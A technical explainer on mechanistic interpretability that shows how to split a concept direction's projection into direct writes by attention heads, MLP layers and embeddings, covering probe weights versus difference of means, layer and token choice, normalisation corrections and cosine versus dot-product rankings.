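# Attributing a Linear Concept Direction to the Model Components That Write It

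## What it means for a component to write a concept direction

Attributing a concept direction to model components is a task in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. As a language model processes a text, its state at each point in the computation is a long list of numbers, called an activation. For many concepts, such as positive sentiment or the refusal of a harmful request, researchers can find a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation tends to be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. That vector is a concept direction, and the dot product is the activation's projection onto it. Attribution means finding which parts of the model, and which words of the text, produce this projection.

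### How a transformer layer adds to the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. At a given token position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix, and outputs the weighted sum. This is how information moves from one token to another. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final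 vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, the scores for each possible next token.

Attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it, where writing means only adding a vector. The paper also shows that each head can be treated as writing separately. Standard code concatenates the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one output matrix, but this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and summing the products.

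It follows that the residual stream at any point is a plain sum. At one token position, after layer $L$,

$$x = e + \sum_{\ell \le L} \sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell \le L} m_{\ell}$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP layer in layer $\ell$. Anything that appears as a term in this sum is a component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so at the end of the model the sum has 157 terms: 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the embedding. (Some models also add constant bias vectors, which contribute a fixed amount whatever the text.)

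Now take the dot product of both sides with a concept direction $v$:

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot e + \sum_{\ell \le L} \sum_{h} v \cdot a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell \le L} v \cdot m_{\ell}$$

A dot product distributes over addition, so the projection is exactly the sum of one number per component. Each number is that component's direct write. For example, a hypothetical projection of 6.0 might consist of 0.5 from the embedding, 4.0 from one head, 3.0 from an MLP layer and −1.5 from a head in a later layer, with every other component near zero.

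Negative terms like the last one occur in practice. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier layers wrote by reading information and adding its negative. A small projection can therefore be the sum of large writes that cancel.

The split is arithmetically exact, but it shows little about how the terms depend on one another. Each head and MLP layer computes its output nonlinearly from the stream, which includes what earlier components wrote. An MLP layer that writes 3.0 along the direction in one text might write nothing along it in another because a head ten layers earlier produced a different output.

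### Concept directions

All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that models encode features of a text as directions, or small sets of directions, in activation space. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the older of the two usual ways to find such a direction. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations at some layer, and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learns a flat boundary between the groups, and the concept direction is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to that boundary.

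The other way, which needs no training, is to subtract the mean activation over texts that lack the concept from the mean over texts that have it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, obtained a refusal direction for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They took the difference between the two mean activations at layer 15 and scaled it to length one. A probe and a difference of means generally don't give the same vector, so the choice affects every later step.

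A direction found in either way is a property of the activations, not of any one component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a component, which is a place where computation happens, from a feature, which is a variable that the activations represent. A component can write many directions, and many other components can write the same ones. A probe can also find a direction that the model doesn't use. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that activations correlate with labels, but not that the model relies on the information for its predictions.

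### Direct writes, indirect effects and downstream use

People often confuse three questions about a concept direction: which components write the projection directly, which cause it by altering what later components write, and which use it afterwards in computing the model's output. Attribution covers direct writes and indirect effects, but not downstream use.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between direct and indirect contributions. It studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop together and John then hands a drink to somebody. The model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". A few heads in the last layers, called "name movers", write this answer directly by attending to "Mary" and copying the name into the stream at the final position. Another group of heads, in earlier layers, contributes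 indirectly by making the name movers attend less to "John", which leaves more attention for "Mary". Ranking components only by how much "Mary" they add to the stream would identify the name movers but could easily miss the earlier heads.

The same thing happens in much larger models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. They measured each component's direct effect on the logit of the correct letter. For the 45 components with the largest positive direct effects, they then replaced each one's output in turn to measure its total effect (direct plus indirect). The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". Head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect, because it acts mostly by feeding information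 to later heads that write the letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had markedly smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested that later layers may reduce logits that are too large, and that mixing activations from two prompts may itself distort the measurement.

The relation between the two effects takes one line of algebra. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits a head's part in the logits by linearity into a term for the head's own output and a term for everything the model computes after it. The same step works for a concept direction. Write $c$ for a component's output and $R(c)$ for the sum of all that later components write, up to the layer where one reads the projection. If one replaces $c$ with some other value $c'$, the projection changes by

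$$v \cdot (c - c') + v \cdot \big(R(c) - R(c')\big)$$

The left part is the direct effect and the right part is the indirect effect. The subtraction matters because $R(c)$ alone includes much that later components would have written anyway. An indirect effect is therefore defined only relative to some alternative.

For that reason, most methods compare two runs of the model. The clean run is the one the researcher wants to explain, and the corrupted run, often on an altered prompt, supplies the replacement activations. The baseline is the value against which one measures a component's contribution. A raw direct write, $v \cdot c$, uses a baseline of zero, and choosing another baseline can change how the components rank.

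Gradients, which many of the faster methods use, can mix a component's direct and indirect effects. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, for attributions between small parts of a model, that the ordinary partial derivative of a later activation with respect to an earlier one measures influence along every path, direct and indirect. Looking only at neighbouring layers does not isolate the direct part, because what a component adds to the residual stream stays there and may directly affect much later layers. The paper's method instead controls which paths the gradient can take back through the model.

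Testing how later components use a direction requires different experiments. The usual one is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, or removes the direction from them, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, later components respond to the direction, but the experiment doesn't show which earlier components wrote it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu distinguish two circuits. The "reconstruction circuit" is the set of connections before the chosen layer that restore the projection after an intervention has disturbed it, and the "transmission circuit" is the set of connections after that layer that carry a change in the direction to the output. They warn that a circuit that transmits steering is not necessarily the one that produces the behaviour without steering. Steering moves the activation to a value the researcher chose,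 and the model may respond through connections it hardly uses otherwise.

### From output tokens to internal directions

Splitting a projection into component terms began at the model's output. A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream and that token's output vector, so projecting each component's output onto the same vector gives that component's share of the logit. This technique is called direct logit attribution, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) credits it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Often the quantity of interest is the model's preference for one token over another, and the direction is then the difference between the two output vectors. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses a contrastive direction of this kind to distinguish two possible answers, with component scores that add up to the total projection onto it.

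Direct logit attribution measures the direct effects of all components in one run of the model, which made the Chinchilla study practical. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 5,200 heads and MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of these (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect on the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts.

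Transformers rescale the final residual stream before they compute logits, and the scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so the components' contributions to the logits are not quite independent. The standard remedy is to fix the factor at its value from the run. With this approximation, the component scores in one worked example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) added up to 0.04 logits more than the true margin of 4.31. The approximation can fail when one deletes components in the last few layers, according to Lieberum and colleagues, because those layers contribute most of the final scale. A concept direction defined on the unscaled residual stream avoids the rescaling problem.

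An internal concept direction is harder to work with than a token's output vector in two respects. The output vector is part of the model's weights, and the model certainly uses it, whereas a concept direction is estimated from data and may be slightly wrong or mixed up with something else. Projections onto a concept direction are also harder to interpret than logits, which directly determine the model's predictions. A projection of 6.0 means little until it is compared with the values for other texts.

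These difficulties are worth taking on because the next token can be a poor guide to what the model represents. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform...", where a model may well predict "removed". An attribution for that word explains a harmless continuation but does not directly explain how the model recognised the toxic message, even though a toxicity probe on the same activations may give a high score.

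Palit and colleagues traced both the probe's score and the next-token logit back to features, which here are sparse directions learned to stand in for the model's MLP layers. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, to test how independent the score and the logit are. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, removing the probe-specific features cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the top predicted token. Removing the token-specific features changed the prediction for every prompt and left the average score nearly unchanged at 101.8.

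The two traces are less separate than these figures make them look, because the test leaves out the features they share. Removing those shared features lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the predicted token in 38% of cases. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness. Removing its probe-specific features lowered the score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in a quarter of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta, the same removal had almost no effect on the score. Still, the toxicity result is enough to show that explaining the next token doesn't explain an internal direction.

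## Choosing the direction, the layer and the token position to explain

Before attributing a projection, a researcher has to choose the vector, the layer at which to read the residual stream, and one or more token positions. Each choice changes which components can receive credit.

### Classifier weights or a difference of means

A classifier's weight vector is a tool for reading a concept out of the activations. A difference of means describes how the activations change when the concept is present. In work on brain recordings that applies to any linear classifier, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weight vector a filter and the vector that describes the change a pattern. Their simplest example has two measurement channels, which can stand here for two coordinates of the residual stream:

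$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Suppose $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ is noise unrelated to it. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although $x_2$ contains no signal and its weight only cancels noise. The pattern is (1, 0), because only $x_1$ changes when $s$ does.

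Suppose three components produce these values. Component A writes $s$ into the first coordinate, B writes $d$ into the first, and C writes $d$ into the second. On a prompt where $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, their direct writes along the classifier weights are 1, 5 and −5. These add up to 1, the correct signal, but C's write is five times as large as A's in magnitude even though C writes no signal. Along the pattern, the direct writes are 1, 5 and 0. C no longer gets any credit, but B still does, and the projection is 6 instead of 1, so the pattern gives a noisier reading on a single prompt.

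Averaging over matched positive and negative prompts fixes this if the noise is independent of the label. We subtract each component's mean write on the negative prompts from its mean write on the positive ones. The noise has the same average in both groups, so the difference is zero for B and C along either vector, and only A's contribution remains.

Averaging doesn't help if the noise is correlated with the label. Let $s$ be 1 on positive prompts and 0 on negative ones, and let $d$ average 0.5 higher on the positive prompts. Along (1, −1), A now gets 1, B gets 0.5 and C gets −0.5. The difference of means shifts from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and along that vector A gets 1.5, B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.25. B and C write no signal but get 40% of the total. The remedy is to build prompt pairs that differ as little as possible apart from the concept.

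A coordinate without any signal can even receive the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, but the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The best classifier puts twice as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first, which raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Anyone who already has a classifier can convert its weights $w$ into the corresponding pattern $a$ by multiplying them by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

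$$a \propto \Sigma w$$

The two vectors point the same way in general only if the coordinates are uncorrelated. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that fitting the pattern directly to the labels of a yes-or-no concept gives the difference of class means.

In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They trained probes to predict which activations would produce the correct answer. Across 150 probes, the median cosine between the weights and the pattern (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern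 and the difference of means was 0.99. The weights also varied more with the training data than the difference of means did. Each probe had five versions, trained on different subsets of the questions. For the least similar pair of versions, the median cosine between weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two vectors in image classifiers, using concepts they had inserted themselves, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. The classifier weights better separated images with the concept from those without it, but the difference of means was closer to the change in activations that the concept caused, in every layer they tested. Measuring closeness to that change favours the difference of means, because the change is itself a difference between activations, though attribution is meant to explain such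 changes.

### Belrose's argument for the difference of means

Belrose (2023), in a blog post for EleutherAI, gives a more general argument. Let $\delta$ be the difference of means, and let $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$ be any linear predictor that predicts the labels better than the best constant guess. Belrose proves that $\beta \cdot \delta$ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the predictor's average score would be no higher on positive examples than on negative ones. For the usual loss functions, replacing every score with the overall average would then not raise the loss, so the predictor could not be better than the best constant guess.

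If someone wants to raise the model's own reading of the concept without knowing which $\beta$ the model uses, only an edit along $\delta$ is certain to work, because any part of the edit perpendicular to $\delta$ might lower that reading by any amount. This holds even if some labels are wrong, as long as the model's own version of the concept predicts the labels better than a constant guess.

The proof is about edits, and only part of it applies to attribution. A component whose output points exactly along $\delta$ raises the score of every useful linear predictor. Real outputs also have a part perpendicular to $\delta$, which may raise or lower the score depending on $\beta$. A positive direct write along $\delta$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the component raises the quantity the model uses.

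The difference of means is the better default for finding out which components write a concept. Classifier weights are the right choice for explaining why a particular probe gave a high score, because components that cancel noise affect that score.

### The layer

Components after the chosen layer cannot appear in the attribution. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, treat all heads in a layer as one component. A direction read at the input of layer $\ell$ then has $2\ell + 1$ candidates: the embedding, plus the attention and MLP components of each earlier layer. At layer 15, that makes 31 candidates.

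One way to choose the layer is to take the one where the score rises most in a single step, as Palit and colleagues do for their attribution graphs. Much writing happens at that layer, but it may be very early in the model. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, this rule gave layer 1, which leaves almost nothing upstream to attribute the score to.

The layer can also be chosen by held-out accuracy, meaning accuracy on examples not used to fit the direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for a direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts. At each layer, it fits a difference of means on six of seven groups of training prompts and scores it on the remaining group. It repeats this with each group held out in turn and keeps the layer with the best average accuracy. The final test prompts are not used to choose the layer.

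Probes at neighbouring layers can be almost equally accurate even when intervening at those layers affects behaviour quite differently. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured their probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The averages at layers 23, 25 and 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B were all between 0.794 and 0.796. But when they rotated the model's activation towards the mean of the successful activations, the model answered 76% of questions correctly with the rotation at layer 23 and 85% at layer 27.

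A causal rule avoids this problem by choosing the layer where steering changes behaviour most. Siu and colleagues chose their refusal layers on causal grounds, as did Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu. But an intervention may work best at a layer that leaves many later layers to respond to it, and attribution at that layer misses any later components that also write the direction. Reading at a late layer includes more of the components that write the direction, but some of them may only repeat or cancel what earlier components wrote. It is worth re-estimating the direction a few layers later and repeating the attribution there.

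The layer may also depend on the type of direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, compares three directions in Llama-3.1-8B. It shows the difference of means at layer 14, logistic regression weights at layer 20 and a covariance-corrected difference of means at layer 26. Choosing layer 26 instead of layer 14 adds twelve layers of components to the attribution.

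### The token position

For chat models, researchers often read the last token of the prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, because the model starts its reply from there. Attribution at this token misses direct writes at earlier positions. If an MLP layer marks a request as dangerous at the word "bomb", and an attention head later copies that information to the final token, the attribution credits the head rather than the MLP layer.

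One can instead add up the projection over several positions. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu sum over all prompt tokens for directions derived from prompts, and use the generated tokens for directions derived from responses. The split into components stays exact, because a sum over positions is still linear:

$$\sum_t v \cdot x_t = \sum_c \sum_t v \cdot c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the output of component $c$ at position $t$. Summing over positions can hide which position matters. A component that writes 0.1 at each of 200 tokens gets a total of 20, while one that writes 5 at only the final token gets 5, even if the reply depends mainly on that token. Writes of opposite sign at different positions can also cancel, and long prompts count for more than short ones. Averaging removes the effect of length but dilutes a write that occurs at only one position.

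Some papers compromise between using only the last token and averaging over the whole prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer* averages activations over the last eight tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for directions that track whether a model is under evaluation, uses the last token by default but adds an average over all prompt tokens for one model. The direction and the projection to be explained should come from the same positions, because a direction estimated at the final token may not track the concept elsewhere.

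### Scaling and normalisation

Multiplying a direction by a positive constant multiplies every direct write by that constant and leaves the ranking alone. Rescaling the coordinates separately can change the ranking. Researchers often do this before they train a classifier: from each coordinate they subtract its mean $\mu_i$, and then they divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The classifier's score is

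$$\sum_i w_i \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + b = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i} x_i + \text{constant}$$

On the raw residual stream, the direction therefore has entries $w_i/\sigma_i$, the conversion that Mehrafarin and Konstas use. Using $w_i$ instead would overweight a coordinate with a standard deviation of 50 by a factor of 50 relative to one with a standard deviation of 1. The constant term is not part of any component's contribution. If the classifier read activations after one of the model's normalisation layers, the scale also varies from token to token, and one has to fix it at its value from the run, as when attributing logits.

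Differences in scale between coordinates can also distort a difference of means. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numbers models give when asked to rate their own states, reports that one coordinate accounts for a large share of Gemma 3's activation variance. With a plain difference of means, the separation between the two classes collapsed or reversed sign over whole ranges of layers. Dividing each entry of the difference by the activation variance in the same coordinate solved this.

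The division moves the pattern part of the way towards a filter, but it still gives no weight to a coordinate whose mean is the same in both classes. A correction with the full covariance matrix can give such a coordinate weight, as in the example where the second coordinate received double weight. The division is therefore safer for attribution, although it gives little credit to components that write mainly into the high-variance coordinate.

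### Checks to pass before attributing anything

The direction should separate held-out examples. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a classifier can separate a few hundred training prompts perfectly under almost any labelling, so training accuracy means little. The test should also use the same vector as the attribution. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes its data-driven directions from differences of means but measures detection with a separately trained logistic regression. A perfect score from that classifier shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the difference of means captures it.

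A direction may also beat chance only because surface features predict the label. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the best direction in the main experiment had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, 17 points above a baseline that used only such features. Mehrafarin and Konstas addressed a similar problem. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. They trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. In Llama, these averaged an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real probes.

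The next step is to test the direction causally by steering with it on new prompts. Before tracing any connections, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed their refusal direction at layer 15 on 64 harmful prompts. The mean log-odds of refusal, which are positive when refusal is more likely than not, fell from 4.9 to −4.1.

A difference that a probe can read may still fail a causal test. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to build a separate direction for each question, and rotating Llama's activation onto it raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average of these directions over each task's questions, accuracy stayed at 46%. One can still attribute a direction that fails this test, but the result explains something the model represents, with no evidence that it affects behaviour.

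A random direction of the same length shows how large a direct write can be by chance. *Evaluation Awareness* uses such a control for its correlation and classification results, and the same control works for attribution. If a component's output $c$ has length $\lVert c \rVert$ in $n$ dimensions, its dot product with a random unit vector typically has size $\lVert c \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. For an output of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6, so a direct write of 2 could easily arise by chance. For an output of length 5, the same write would be about 25 times the typical size. This control is lenient because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. A stricter control is the difference of means between groups with shuffled labels, scaled to the same length.

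Finally, the direction should replicate on a different dataset, because agreement between subsets of one dataset can be misleading. Mehrafarin and Konstas found near-perfect agreement between subsets for their differences of means, but their Llama probes fell from an average AUROC of 0.84 on their own task to 0.66 on other tasks. If positive prompts are longer than negative ones throughout a dataset, every subset will give the same direction, contaminated by prompt length. A second dataset without that length difference can expose the problem if the two directions have a low cosine or give different rankings of components.

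## Measuring each component's direct write to the direction

After choosing the direction, the layer and the token position, a researcher can measure every direct write by running the model once on each prompt, without computing gradients or changing the model's computation. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) calls this technique direct feature attribution, by analogy with direct logit attribution, and uses it to explain sparse features in the outputs of attention layers. The same arithmetic works for any fixed vector.

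### The procedure

The procedure needs two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without. On each prompt $p$, record the output $c(p)$ of every component up to the chosen layer, at the chosen token position, and take its dot product with $v$. Then average these direct writes within each set and subtract:

$$D_c = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P^+} \, v \cdot c(p) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P^-} \, v \cdot c(p)$$

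Here $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the positive and negative prompts, and $D_c$ is what component $c$ contributes to the difference in mean projection between them.

The last step is to check the sums. On any one prompt, the direct writes should add up to the projection computed from the residual stream, and the values of $D_c$ should add up to the gap. The single-prompt check is stricter, because an error that is the same on every prompt cancels in the gap. Many models run in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two sides won't match exactly, but the mismatch should be small compared with the largest writes. A bigger mismatch means a term is missing or counted twice. Repeating the comparison after each layer shows where the error enters.

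Heads need an extra step, because most code stores their results before the multiplication by the output matrix. If $z_h$ is the stored result of head $h$ and $W_h$ is that head's block of the output matrix, the direct write is

$$v \cdot (W_h z_h) = (W_h^\top v) \cdot z_h$$

The right-hand side takes less computation, because one computes $W_h^\top v$ once per head and each prompt then needs only a dot product with 64 entries instead of 768 in GPT-2 small. Kissane and colleagues likewise cut a feature's weight vector into one slice per head. The dot products of each slice with its head's result add up to the feature's value before its nonlinearity, leaving out a constant.

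Averaging and taking a dot product are both linear, so one can also average the outputs first and project them afterwards. Two mean vectors per component are then enough to attribute any other direction at the same position without running the model again. The writes on individual prompts are still worth keeping, because a mean difference of 2.5 could come from a difference of 2.5 on every prompt or from 25 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and these need different explanations.

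The measurement should use new prompts, separate from those used to compute the direction. Suppose $v$ is a difference of means scaled to length one. On the prompts used to compute $v$, the gap in mean projection equals the length of the unscaled difference by construction, so its size is no evidence that the direction generalises. The individual terms are also biased upwards, because chance variation in each component's output contributed to $v$ and then counts as agreement with it.

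### An example with four components

Suppose a small model has four components that write before the chosen layer: the embedding, heads A and B, and an MLP layer M. Their direct writes on one positive and one negative prompt are:

| Component | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Head B | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
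| MLP M | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

M has the largest direct write on the positive prompt, nearly half of the total. But it writes almost as much on the negative prompt, so it accounts for only 0.5 of the 4.5 gap between the prompts, or 11%. Head A accounts for 56%. The embedding writes 2.0 on both prompts, so it contributes nothing to the gap.

Head B would be easy to misread. Its write on the positive prompt is negative, which suggests that it works against the concept. It works against the concept much less there than on the negative prompt, though, and this relaxation supplies a third of the gap. Ranking by raw writes puts B last, while ranking by differences puts it second. (The negative prompt is only one possible baseline, and others would split the projection differently.)

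### Biases and normalisation

The sum often fails to match at first because constant terms are missing. GPT-2 adds a bias vector to each attention layer's output after combining the heads. This bias belongs to no single head, so it needs its own term, $v \cdot b$. It cancels in the gap between classes, so omitting it causes a mismatch only on single prompts. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which cancels only if the chosen token has the same position in both sets of prompts.

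Some models, including Google's Gemma 2, normalise the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. For an MLP layer, the remedy is to record the output after this step. For heads, the normalisation acts on their sum. If $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ before normalisation, $\gamma$ is a learned weight for each coordinate, and $s$ is the root mean square of the entries of $\sum_h a_h$, then the head's direct write is

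$$\frac{v \cdot (\gamma \odot a_h)}{s}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With $s$ held at its value from the run, the heads' writes add up exactly to the layer's write. But $s$ depends on all the heads in the layer, so a head can appear to respond to the concept when only its neighbours do. Say that $v \cdot (\gamma \odot a_h)$ is 6 on both prompts, while $s$ is 2 on the positive prompt and 4 on the negative one. The direct writes are then 3 and 1.5, and the head gets a difference of 1.5 although its own output has not changed. Recomputing the difference with one common value of $s$ for both prompts reveals this.

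The same issue arises when a classifier reads activations after a normalisation layer. The standard form, LayerNorm, is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain that one can fold everything here into the neighbouring linear operations except the division by $\sigma$. For a classifier with weights $w$, let $g = \gamma \odot w$, and let $\bar g$ be the mean of its entries. On the raw residual stream, the classifier's direction is then

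$$v = \frac{g - \bar g \mathbf{1}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. In that case the direction is $g/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ as the root mean square.

With $\sigma$ fixed at its value from the run, the direct writes add up to the classifier's score, apart from a constant. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) instead uses the average scale over a dataset to measure one head's direct effect on another. Using an average makes writes easier to compare across prompts, but the writes no longer add up to the score on any one prompt. If $\sigma$ is 10 on a prompt but averages 12 over the dataset, direct writes that should total 6 will total 5.

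Either way, a fixed scale ignores how deleting a component's output would change $\sigma$. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for the final normalisation layer of GPT-2 small. For each head, they compared direct logit attribution at a fixed scale with the true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

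This figure may overstate the problem for comparisons between tokens, because it concerns single logits. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that removing components shrinks the final residual stream, so the normalisation inflates all logits together, and this shared shift cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. It does not cancel in a classifier's score, which has no second logit to subtract. It is therefore sensible to check the top-ranked components by subtracting each one's output from the residual stream, normalising again and recomputing the score. This requires rerunning only the normalisation and the classifier.

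### Dot product or cosine similarity

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, rank heads by cosine similarity rather than by the dot product. The score of a head $h$ is the average cosine between its output and the concept vector over a set of positive prompts:

$$\text{score}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P^+} \frac{v \cdot a_h(p)}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert a_h(p) \rVert}$$

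They keep the 3, 5 or 10 highest-scoring heads, depending on the concept, and call them a module. They choose how many to keep by looking at the sorted scores, where a few heads usually stand out. To test a module, they multiply the outputs of its heads by a single scalar. A scalar above 1 amplifies the concept, and a negative one reverses what the heads write.

Su and colleagues got their clearest result by changing the language of a model's replies. They took a direction for "French" from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few learned directions at a time. They then scored all 208 attention heads of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model, on about 100 texts that strongly activated this direction. The five highest-scoring heads were all in the later part of the model. Multiplying their outputs by −1 cut the share of French replies to 3,188 French questions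 from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the French direction itself lowered the share to 3.98% at best, even after a search over many strengths.

The modules were also stable under further training. Su and colleagues found five-head modules for French, "dog", "San Francisco" and "yelling" in both the chat model and the base model Google had trained it from. Only one head differed, in the "yelling" module. However, the modules are not very specific. When they reversed the "San Francisco" module, the chat model included New York and London in a list of Californian cities, so the heads seem to represent more than San Francisco.

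The evidence is weaker for reasoning, one of several broader concepts Su and colleagues tried, along with safety and image labels. Amplifying the reasoning module raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B. The first gain is about 11 of the benchmark's 1,319 test questions, and they chose the amplification factors by search. The concept vector is also doubtful because it includes whatever the model's activations have in common on any text. They had no negative prompts for reasoning, so they used the mean activation on 100 GSM8K questions.

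These interventions show that the selected heads affect the output, but not that cosine similarity selects better heads than the dot product would. The two can rank heads differently because the dot product equals the cosine times the lengths of both vectors. With a concept vector of length one, a head whose output has length 0.2 and cosine 0.9 writes 0.18 to the direction, while a head whose output has length 20 and cosine 0.2 writes 4. The cosine ranks the first head higher, although the second adds about 22 times as much to the projection. Cosines also don't add up to the projection, so they can't serve as shares of it.

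A high cosine between a head's output and the direction means that the head writes little else on those prompts. This is useful for choosing heads to scale up or down, because scaling a head changes everything it writes. Specialised heads may be rare. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten sparse features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. A head with a large direct write along a refusal direction may therefore also have roles unrelated to refusal.

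The dot product is the right score for explaining a projection, with the cosine as a second column in the table. The ranking by Su and colleagues would also need to change in three ways. It uses only positive prompts, so a head that writes the direction on every text scores as well as one that responds to the concept. It also leaves out MLP layers and covers heads in all layers, including any after the layer where the direction is read. Su and colleagues note that they do not emphasise causality and that a module may include too many or too few heads.

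### What direct writes miss

Oskin measured how strongly writes cancel in 18 models, treating each MLP neuron and each channel of a head's output as a separate component. The writes against the model's predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. The ratio was about 20 in the study's main model, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small and 46,080 such components.

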